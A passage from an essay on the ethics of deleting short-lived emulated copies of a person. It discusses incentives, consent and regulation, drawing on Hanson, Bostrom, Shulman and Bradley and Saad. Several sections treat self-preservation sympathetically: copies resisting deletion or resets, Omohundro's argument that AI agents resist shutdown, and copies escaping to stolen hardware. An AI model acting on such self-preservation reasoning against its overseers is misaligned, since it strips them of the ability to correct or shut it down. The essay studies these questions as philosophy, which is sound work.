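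| What follows a careful last hour | What it is worth to the copy | When it outweighs 2 points of effort |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays the continuing Ruth 4 points | 4 × her concern | Concern above 0.5 |
| The family keeps its good name, worth 10 points in future work | 10 × her concern | Concern above 0.2 |
| The continuing Ruth is spared corrections that would cost her 3 points | 3 × her concern | Concern above 0.67 |
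| The firm archives her, with a 10% chance of waking her to a reward | A tenth of the reward | Reward above 20 points |

A family's reputation can be a strong incentive because one copy's bad behavior may affect the terms for every later copy from the same snapshot. A buyer can reasonably expect the next copy to do the same thing.

Archiving is the only remedy in the table that works on an entirely selfish copy, because it offers her a future of her own. But she has to trust the firm to keep its promise after 17:00, when she can no longer complain. The continuing Ruth can help, because she will still be around to check that the archive exists and sue if it doesn't. The firm could also let the copy talk to someone it had previously archived and woken.

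*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), another piece of fiction, gives similar advice to people running copies of a man called LoadBear. A share of the proceeds gives him a reason to make his work as valuable as possible, whereas he will do as little as he can get away with if all he can hope for is to avoid punishment. It also recommends letting him communicate outside the system he runs on. For a short-lived copy, this could matter more than the share, since it might be the only way to find out that somebody had received the money.

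Some copies would need none of this. If Ruth has always hated handing in sloppy work, she may find it easier to work carefully in her last hour than carelessly.

### Fear and unfinished business

Two copies might both ask at 16:30 for another day, but for different reasons. One is frightened of being deleted. The other is calm, but she has realised that the client's accountant is emptying the staff pension fund, and she wants to stop him.

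An archive might comfort the frightened copy, because it would give her some chance of waking up again. It would do little for the second copy, since the pensions would be gone by the time anyone woke her. If the operator offered to pass her notes to the continuing Ruth and guaranteed that Ruth would act on them, the second copy could stop resisting. The frightened copy would still be afraid, and an extra hour would only postpone her fear until 17:30.

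The two would probably also behave differently. Fear is likely to be worst near the end and interfere with whatever the copy is trying to do. A copy with a purpose has reason to act as soon as she sees the problem, and she may work well and seem content all afternoon because she needs the time. A firm that looks only for signs of distress would miss her. Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party wouldn't reassure her. She may agree that deletion is just forgetting, but she wants to keep what she knows about the accountant from being forgotten.

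Ruth's copy would often have both motives at once, since she may be frightened and also want to see more of her colleague.

### When staying alive is only a means

The copy who wants to save the pensions illustrates an argument Steve Omohundro made about artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but it can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it can reason about the future, it has grounds to resist. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listing self-preservation among the things that are useful for almost any goal.

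Bostrom added that a software agent can have exact duplicates, so keeping one particular instance running may not matter much to it. He thought preserving its goals was in a sense more basic than survival, because the agent needs somebody to keep pursuing them.

A copy already has a human survival drive, so reasoning about whether her goals require her survival can either add to her fear of deletion or work against it. The effect depends on what the other copies know and want. If a thousand copies of Ruth know about the fraud and all want to save the pension fund, they might have a 90% chance of success without this copy and 90.1% with her, which gives her little reason to resist deletion. If she alone knows about the fraud, her first concern should be to tell the others. Her survival matters to the goal only if she can't pass on what she knows, or if nobody would believe it.

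Now suppose the copy's goals have changed. Ruth has always believed that a lawyer must keep a client's secrets whatever the consequences, and at 9:00 the copy believed it too. By 16:00, after a day of reading about people who are going to lose their pensions, the copy thinks the secret should come out. Her siblings would defend the client rather than help her, and so would the fresh copy who takes over her machine. If her plan has a 30% chance with her and none without her, the outcome she now wants depends on her still existing at 17:01.

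This slightly complicates Shulman's idea of regularly resetting copies to keep them loyal. Resets work if the copies run only briefly, but if they run for too long, the firm will be trying to delete the ones whose values have changed most, and those copies have the most reason to object. An honest copy might not notice that her values have changed, because to her it would seem that she had just learned something.

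Copies can also have identical values and still want incompatible things. A reader of Hanson's post on superorganisms pointed out that if every emulation believes the individual is paramount, their agreement gives a superorganism no advantage. Two copies who both think "I must survive" will compete for the same machine. Bostrom's point about duplicates therefore applies only to goals that a sibling could achieve for the copy.

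### Would the siblings take her side?

The continuing Ruth knows better than anyone how the copy thinks. She is also being paid for the copy's day and remembers agreeing to the plan with a clear conscience. She might help if the copy told her about the pensions. She would find it harder to help if the copy wanted a permanent life, because somebody would have to pay for the hardware. Hanson accepts that emulations might be tempted to steal from their own copies to survive, and that shared values would reduce the temptation. He would still rely mainly on property rights, which emulations would need anyway to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by copies of other people.

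The other short-lived copies are in a different position, because they are all about to end as well. If a firm has 1,000 human temps, and each has a 1% chance of walking out on any given day for reasons of their own, about ten leave each day and the firm can plan for that. If the firm instead runs 1,000 copies of Ruth from the same snapshot on nearly the same work, whatever makes one refuse will probably make many of the others refuse at about the same time. In the extreme case, all 1,000 refuse on the hundredth day after 99 days without a refusal.

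Caplan sees little reason to fear organised rebellion, since he expects owners to breed emulations for docility. He may be right about organised rebellion, but copies of one person could all stop work on the same afternoon without communicating. Docility would make such a stoppage rarer but no less sudden. The firm could spread the risk by hiring copies of several different people, although it would then lose some of the benefit of copying its best lawyer.

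### Who controls the hardware?

The first human emulations would have almost no room to resist, because they would run on a machine that somebody else could switch off. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, which has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is preparing to emulate a human. The company expects to get the emulation working by trial and error, while running extensive, legally required safety tests in a high-security laboratory. An emulation that woke up there and objected to being deleted could do little except tell the staff.

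Cost would also keep early copies dependent on their operators. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need as much computing power as 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. Few people could afford to run an escaped copy at that price. The price would also rule out ordinary work such as drafting contracts. Even at top speed, each hour a copy experienced would cost at least $4,000, so the price would have to fall at least fortyfold before it could compete with a lawyer who charged $100 an hour. By the time short-lived copies are cheap enough for ordinary firms to use, they will also be much cheaper for a sympathiser or a thief to run.

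Security then becomes more important than price. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risks of the technology depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but they thought it more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. In the first case, a copy who objects at 16:00 is in something like a labour dispute. She can plead, bargain or work badly, and the worst outcome for the firm is a lost contract. In the second, a copy who refuses deletion could end up running on somebody else's machines, as could copies stolen by criminals or foreign governments.

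Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because there would be more emulations at the start. If that also meant a wider mix of people, it would reduce the chance of a whole workforce sharing one breaking point. They tentatively favoured developing the technology in the open, with free software, if the computers could be kept secure. If serious security flaws are unavoidable, openness may make matters worse.

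Enforceable rights to processor time would make conflict less likely to spread, but the outcome would depend on who holds them. If the firm owns the copy's next hour of processor time, good security ensures that she is deleted on schedule. If the law gave her that hour, the same security would stop the firm from taking it back.

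## Would consent given in advance make deletion acceptable?

Good security can enforce any law about the hour after 17:00, but people still have to decide what that law should be. The firm's strongest claim is that Ruth, the contract lawyer, agreed to the deletion before the short-lived copy existed.

### The terms of a life

At 8:59 Ruth can read the schedule and refuse to fork, so she comes close to negotiating the conditions of her own birth. Hanson regards this chance to agree in advance as an advantage that emulations have over humans.

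He also thinks that most of these lives would be worth having. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an email argument with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson said that creating somebody with a life worth living is a good deed, and that he appreciates other people having done it for him. He even accepts what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small population of very happy people. By this reasoning, Ruth's agreement benefits everyone involved. She earns a fee, the firm gets its contract, and the copy, which would otherwise never have existed, gets an interesting day.

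In 1982, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that tests this argument. A couple who don't want children accept money from a rich man to conceive a child who will be his slave. The child's life is worth living, and she would never have existed without the deal. Hardly anyone would conclude that the man may keep her as a slave. Once she exists, she has the same claims as any other child, whatever her parents intended.

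Hanson could answer that the copy remembers consenting, whereas nobody asked the child. This difference is important, but it helps the firm only if consent given at 8:59 still counts at 16:59.

### Does the copy have to keep Ruth's promise?

The firm has trouble relying on Ruth's consent whichever theory of personal identity is right. If the copy is a new person who came into existence at 9:00, Ruth agreed to somebody else's death, which she had no right to do. If the copy is the person who agreed, the promise was her own, but people can usually change their minds about what happens to their bodies. A volunteer can leave a drug trial halfway through, and a kidney donor can back out on the way to the operating theatre, even if a patient is waiting.

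In an *advance directive*, a person writes down, while she is competent, what doctors should do once she no longer is. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that doctors should respect the directive even if the patient now has dementia and seems content, because she wrote it when she could still judge what would make her life as a whole go well. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient as she is now has interests of her own, and may no longer care about the values in the directive.

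A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to act on advance consent. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia who had earlier asked for euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she tried to get up during the procedure, her family held her still. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled the next year that doctors may act on a written request if the patient can no longer express her will.

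That reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth's copy. At 16:59 she can explain what she agreed to and why she now disagrees. She is as competent as Ruth was at 8:59, and she knows more, including what it is like to be the copy.

A *self-binding contract* is a closer comparison because it is meant to overrule a later refusal. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Some people with bipolar disorder ask their doctors in advance to treat them during an episode even if they refuse at the time. In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed answers from 565 people with the disorder and found that 82% favoured such arrangements, many because they expected the illness to distort their thinking.

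The firm could say that fear distorts the copy's thinking in the same way, and that Ruth saw the matter more clearly in the morning. That is a fair point about a copy who panics in her last minute, but a poor one if she has calmly wanted to save the pension fund since two o'clock.

Ulysses also sails home afterwards and can thank his crew. The patient recovers and can rewrite her instructions if she thinks the doctors were wrong to follow them. The copy has no later self who could approve or complain, and the benefits go to the firm and the continuing Ruth. In this respect her agreement is more like selling oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill thought the law shouldn't enforce such a sale, because the seller gives up the freedom that justifies respecting people's choices.

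One possible compromise comes from employment law. English and American courts generally won't force someone to carry out a contract to work, but they may make her pay for breaking it. If judges treated the copy this way, the firm could claim the cost of its hardware from the continuing Ruth, who took the fee, but it couldn't delete a copy who objected. Hanson could object that firms would then start fewer copies, and many people would miss a day they would have enjoyed. How many fewer depends on how often copies object and what the firm then has to provide.

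Ruth's consent in the morning would still matter under such a rule, because it shows that she knew the terms and makes it fair to charge her if the plan fails. If the copy also agrees at 16:59, it is much harder to say that the firm has wronged her.

### Consent from people chosen to give it

The firm could ask again at 16:59, but it also has unusual ways of getting the answer it wants.

The least objectionable way to get consent is to choose people who don't mind being deleted. Hospitals choose willing kidney donors, and a donor's consent is no less valid because other people refused. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they don't think consent reliably protects even minds as capable as human adults. They worry, among other things, that market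 demand for compliance could lead a single unusually compliant individual to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

If a million human workers accept a job, that is some evidence that the terms are decent. But if the workers are all copies of one docile person, we learn only what that person thinks, however many of them accept. Each copy's permission may still be valid.

Repeated asking is worse. Suppose the copy has a 10% chance of agreeing to deletion each time the operator asks, depending on how he phrases it. If he restores her saved state after each refusal and tries again, he has a 65% chance of getting a yes within ten attempts, and over 99% within 50. The signed form would show only the yes, so an inspector would also need a record of the refusals to judge her consent properly.

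Copies may also be deleted during training, as in an example from Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). The imaginary company OpenMind builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first. Over millions of subjective years, the company adjusts her by trial and error until she is useful and safe, routinely deleting copies along the way.

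OpenMind might try to justify all this by getting Emma's consent, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this would work. Her consent can't cover the process that produces it, because that process has to happen before she can consent. It can't be informed either, because the company keeps deceiving her to test how she behaves. They add that we should demand better evidence of consent when a procedure harms somebody for other people's benefit, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger. And because Emma's mind keeps changing, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

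Ruth's case is better than Emma's because she was a competent adult before anyone scanned her, and the firm can show her the whole contract. But the problem of a changing mind applies fully to her copy. The problem of the first consent also returns if the firm trains a thousand copies to accept deletion and keeps the calmest one, because some of the other 999 may have refused to the end.

It might be better to create someone who wanted this life from the start. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its deepest wish is to dive into the sun and send back data, and it enjoys doing so enormously. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating it would be wrong if the mission were trivial enough, because a being willing to die for something trivial lacks self-respect. By that standard, a short-lived treaty inspector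 might be acceptable, but a copy who ends her life after checking clause numbers probably wouldn't be. Bradley and Saad add that such a being should be able to reflect on its values and change them, and its consent could lapse if they changed.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give a better defence of shaping what a mind wants. They consider why people object to engineering a child's inclinations, and identify two ways that programming a mind from scratch differs. The programmer has to give the mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default to leave alone. The programmer may also be able to avoid the inner conflict that engineered desires could cause in a human.

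Neither point helps a firm that edits Ruth. She has a default, the woman the firm scanned, and her edited wish to accept deletion would have to coexist with the rest of her human survival drive. The defence is much stronger for an artificial mind that was never anyone else.

### If nobody is afraid

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Hanson in an online exchange that he was more troubled by uploads who love life and die anyway than by copies who agree to end after a task. An upload on subsistence wages who earns slightly less than she expected can't pay for the hardware she runs on. She can't afford insurance either, because rivals who go without it will undercut her. Over time, ordinary bad luck would kill enormous numbers of people who wanted to live.

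Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think most animals, and most humans in history, would have been better off never existing. He said that almost any competitive world contains a lot of death if death is defined broadly enough, but that individuals need not often feel terror as it approaches, because terror depends far more on framing and psychology.

Armstrong answered that he preferred better lives to more lives. He said he would happily accept a future without mathematicians, without men and without any copy of himself, if that would avoid a world with so much death and so little individual choice. When another participant pressed him to compare his scenario with the present, Hanson said it would add trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him.

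Hanson is probably right about terror, since a deletion without warning gives a copy nothing to be afraid of, and people can look forward to an hour they will forget. But this only answers an objection about suffering, and Armstrong also objected that people would lose lives they wanted to keep. Hanson has to answer that second objection with his claim that a short life is better than none, and Kavka's case shows that this claim isn't enough by itself.

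A firm could remove the fear by concealing the copy's deletion from her. After the fork, the continuing Ruth and the copy each have a sealed envelope, and the firm could tell them not to open it. Bradley and Saad count large-scale deception as a separate wrong when it isn't mainly for the benefit of the person deceived. But keeping something from a person at her own request is different. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. If Ruth asks the firm not to tell her copy, and the copy can still find out by opening the envelope, the secrecy seems fairly harmless.

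Hiding the deadline from a copy still has drawbacks. She can't pass on what she has learned about the accountant, say goodbye to her colleague, or object. The firm therefore gives up the second consent, at 16:59, and has to rely entirely on the first.

The absence of fear also doesn't show that she loses nothing. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought death couldn't harm us, because we no longer exist once it has happened. If he was right, an unannounced deletion harms nobody. But killing a healthy man in his sleep would also harm nobody if he had no family or friends, and few people believe that.

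### What a deleted copy loses

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the standard answer to Epicurus in 1970. On his *deprivation* account, death harms a person by taking away the good things she would have had if she had lived. The loss can harm her even if she never experiences it, just as a man can be worse off because his friends betray him behind his back. The account also explains why Keats's death at 25 seems more tragic than Tolstoy's at 82.

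Suppose Ruth's copy would have 40 more good years if the operator spared her. On the deprivation account, she loses those 40 years whether he deletes her after eight hours or after a year, because the future she would have had is about the same in both cases. If we instead count what he erases, she loses far more after a year, because she has more memories by then.

But it is hard to say how long she would have lived. She doesn't age, so she might have lived for thousands of years, but she might also have run out of money within a week. The firm can't reduce the harm by saying that it would otherwise have deleted her at 17:05, just as a poisoner can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else was waiting with a gun. Shulman and Bostrom describe short-lived digital minds as psychologically mature but young, with long potential lives and very short life expectancies. They suggest that if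 dying young is a large deprivation, or unfair when others live long, such minds may have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life or to other compensation.

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), thought the deprivation account was wrong about babies. A newborn has more years to lose than a woman of twenty, yet most people think the woman's death is worse. He proposed that the strength of a person's interest in a future good depends on how closely she is connected to the later self who would enjoy it. He called an interest measured this way a *time-relative interest*. In one example, a twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her a long and happy life but erase her memories and radically change her personality. She might hesitate to take it because the person who would enjoy those years seems remote from her.

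We can illustrate the idea by multiplying the years ahead by the average strength of the connection, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. A newborn with 80 years ahead and an average connection of 0.1 has an interest worth 8 years. The woman of twenty, with 60 years ahead and an average of 0.6, has an interest worth 36 years. For Ruth's copy, suppose the connection falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a century. Even if she could live for a thousand years, her interest would be worth only 50 years, because the connection would be zero after the first hundred.

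This makes her loss comparable to that of an ordinary adult who dies, rather than a loss of a thousand years. Her death still isn't trivial. She has existed for eight hours, but unlike a newborn she has forty years of memories and plans for next week, so McMahan's reason for discounting a baby's death doesn't apply to her.

| What happens to the copy | Deprivation | Time-relative interests |
|---|---|---|
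| Deletion after eight hours, siblings survive | She loses her whole future | Nearly as bad as an ordinary adult's death, unless her link to a sibling counts |
| Deletion after a year, siblings survive | About the same | About the same, but a sibling makes up for less of it |
| Deletion after either period, no siblings or snapshots | The same loss to her | The same, with no sibling to make up for any of it |
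| Archiving | She loses only what she misses, if somebody runs her again | The same, because she wakes as closely connected to herself as before |

A surviving sibling reduces the copy's loss only if the sibling's future is partly the copy's own. Parfit's followers might say it is, especially if the two diverged only eight hours ago. McMahan would disagree, because he thought rational concern for one's own future depends on the same brain continuing to work. For the copy, the nearest equivalent is her own program continuing to run.

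Archiving is better than deletion on both accounts, if her future would be good. If the archive has a 10% chance of running again, she keeps about a tenth of what she would otherwise lose. Archiving also lets people run her again if they later decide they were wrong about copies.

Shulman and Bostrom also raise the possibility that death is bad in itself, as well as for what it takes away. If so, running many short lives does much more harm than running one long one. A machine that runs and deletes three copies a day makes 87,600 deletions in 80 years, whereas a human life of that length contains one death.

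Hanson could reply that keeping an old copy running takes up hardware that could run a new one, who would also enjoy her day. But a benefit to one person doesn't normally make up for a harm to another. Bradley and Saad point out that a thief doesn't repair the wrong to his victim by giving a stranger a generous present.

### When is destroying a copy wrong?

Bradley and Saad argue from common sense that destroying a person usually wrongs her seriously, unless there is a special excuse such as self-defence. OpenMind can't use that excuse for the incoherent early Emmas, who threatened nobody. Deleting the later ones is like assassinating innocent scientists because somebody could misuse their skills, and OpenMind created any danger that Emma poses.

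They apply the same argument to Antony, an imaginary AI system from 2030 that doesn't come from a brain scan. It is harder to tell whether Antony has interests that matter morally, but if he does, making him safe would plausibly involve destroying versions of him too. They think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has such interests at 50% or more. They argue that even a 1% chance would call for a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they run.

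In the firm's favour, common sense about killing comes from a world where nobody has a duplicate, so it may not be a good guide to a copy who has lived for ten minutes and has a thousand siblings. Bradley and Saad partly allow for this by accepting that a person may survive some kinds of division and memory loss. Their argument is strongest when a copy has diverged far from its siblings or when no sibling remains.

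In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) took a similar approach to emulated animals, whose moral status he considered uncertain. He proposed judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse. This part of his argument holds even if the emulated mouse feels nothing, because it concerns the person doing the pinching. The analogy would count against deleting Ruth's copy, but it gives less guidance about restoring her from a snapshot, which has no real-life equivalent.

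### Hughes's case for regulation

Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book, and their debate began when Hanson complained that the book misrepresented him. Hanson said he had been predicting what would happen without much regulation, as economists usually do first, and hadn't ruled regulation out.

Hughes and Hanson did disagree about people who don't exist yet. Hughes thinks only existing people have rights, so a government that limits copying wrongs nobody and is then able to treat the copies it does allow decently. Hanson thinks that preventing vast numbers of good lives counts seriously against a limit, though not necessarily decisively. He also gives Ruth's copy more support than one might expect, because he thinks copies would diverge quickly enough that we should mostly treat them as separate individuals and not as one clan.

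Hughes proposed labour laws for this world, such as a limit of 50 hours a week even if drugs let everybody work longer. He would also reserve at least 30% of each upload's computing time for its own unpaid activities. He mentioned David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send out copies that last 48 hours, and the copies agonise over whether they have a right to life. Hughes admitted that nobody had a good solution and thought this was a reason to introduce such copies cautiously.

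Hanson's main objection was that enforcement would be difficult. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1 million a year, or secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies won't complain, because they share his interest in the business. To catch him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer in the world that could run an upload.

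Hughes replied that employers already evade minimum wage laws and that the solution is better enforcement. He expected technology to make detection cheaper, but agreed that global governance would be necessary. He also conceded that democracies can waste a great deal of money and liberty on policing.

Hanson's objection is much stronger against a minimum wage than against a rule that protects copies who object to deletion, because the businessman's copies are willing to break the wage law. A copy who has changed her mind about deletion has a strong reason to report the firm, if she can reach somebody outside it before 17:00.

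### What the rules would cost

The cheapest rule is to require an archive. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of the most advanced AI systems whenever an instance ends, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the systems' running costs on this may be reasonable. The earlier high estimate for Ruth's copy was larger, at 0.3% of her day's machine time, but both figures are small.

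Where storing the final state is too expensive, they would keep enough information to reconstruct it exactly. For Ruth's copy, this could mean the 9:00 snapshot, a record of everything she saw and heard, and any random numbers the program used. Restoring her 17:00 state would mean running the whole day again, including any experiences she would not want to repeat.

Bradley and Saad doubt that backups are enough. They ask when a company should make them and what would guarantee that nobody destroys them later. They also worry that saving backups multiplies wrongful creation, but this seems to apply only when somebody runs a backup, since a stored file creates no new experience. Their other concerns are serious. A law that requires an archive but never requires anyone to run it might not protect the copy in practice.

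A right to continue would offer her more. Nobody has worked out such a right in detail, but Shulman and Bostrom's argument about short lives suggests one. Suppose that any copy who objects at 16:59 can retire permanently at a thousandth of her working speed. If hardware prices halve every two years, each retirement would cost as much as about 25 machine-hours at today's prices. If 5% of copies object, the average cost of an eight-hour copy rises by 16%. An ordinary lawyer uses 24 machine-hours for the same work, so the copies would still be cheaper for the firm unless more than 64% of them objected.

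At full speed, the same right would cost a thousand times as much, so short-lived copies would stop being worthwhile if more than about one in 1,600 objected. Many more than that probably would object, since objecting would get them a long life at the firm's expense. A generous right to continue would therefore come close to a ban on short-lived copies, and Hanson would count the lives that never started among its harms.

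Other rules act earlier or more indirectly:

- *A bond before copying.* Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could have a baby every few minutes, societies might require parents to deposit enough money to meet the child's needs. Ruth's firm could deposit 25 machine-hours for each copy and get them back if she agreed to end. It would then gain from pressuring her, so somebody else should ask the question.
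- *A veto by an earlier self.* Bostrom and Shulman propose letting saved states judge later changes to a mind after seeing the effects. Before a firm used an edited Ruth who didn't mind deletion, it would have to wake the unedited Ruth and get her approval. This would cost a few machine-hours for each edit, plus whatever the firm owed the woman it had woken.
- *A tax on mistreatment.* Bradley and Saad suggest a tax that rises with the strength of the signs that a system matters morally and with how badly its owner would be treating it if it did. Since archiving costs so little, even a tax of 1% of the copy's running costs would make it cheaper than erasing her in most cases.
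- *A moratorium.* Bradley and Saad also raise the possibility of a worldwide halt to more advanced systems and emulations until people know how to treat them properly. It would delay most of the benefits, and they accept that it may be unrealistic.

A firm that adopted an expensive rule alone would lose business to its competitors, so Bostrom and Shulman would prefer countries and companies to act together. Bradley and Saad warn that if every company uses its rivals as an excuse, they will create the race they say they fear. Competition gives a firm little excuse for refusing to archive its copies, because a competitor that didn't archive could undercut it by only a fraction of a per cent.

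To enforce all these rules, someone would have to check what happens inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a service like those that protect children from abuse, with digital inspectors who report any crimes and then discard their memories of everything else they saw. To protect other copies from deletion, an inspector would agree to lose those memories of her day's work, and the authorities would have to make sure that she still agreed at the end of the day.
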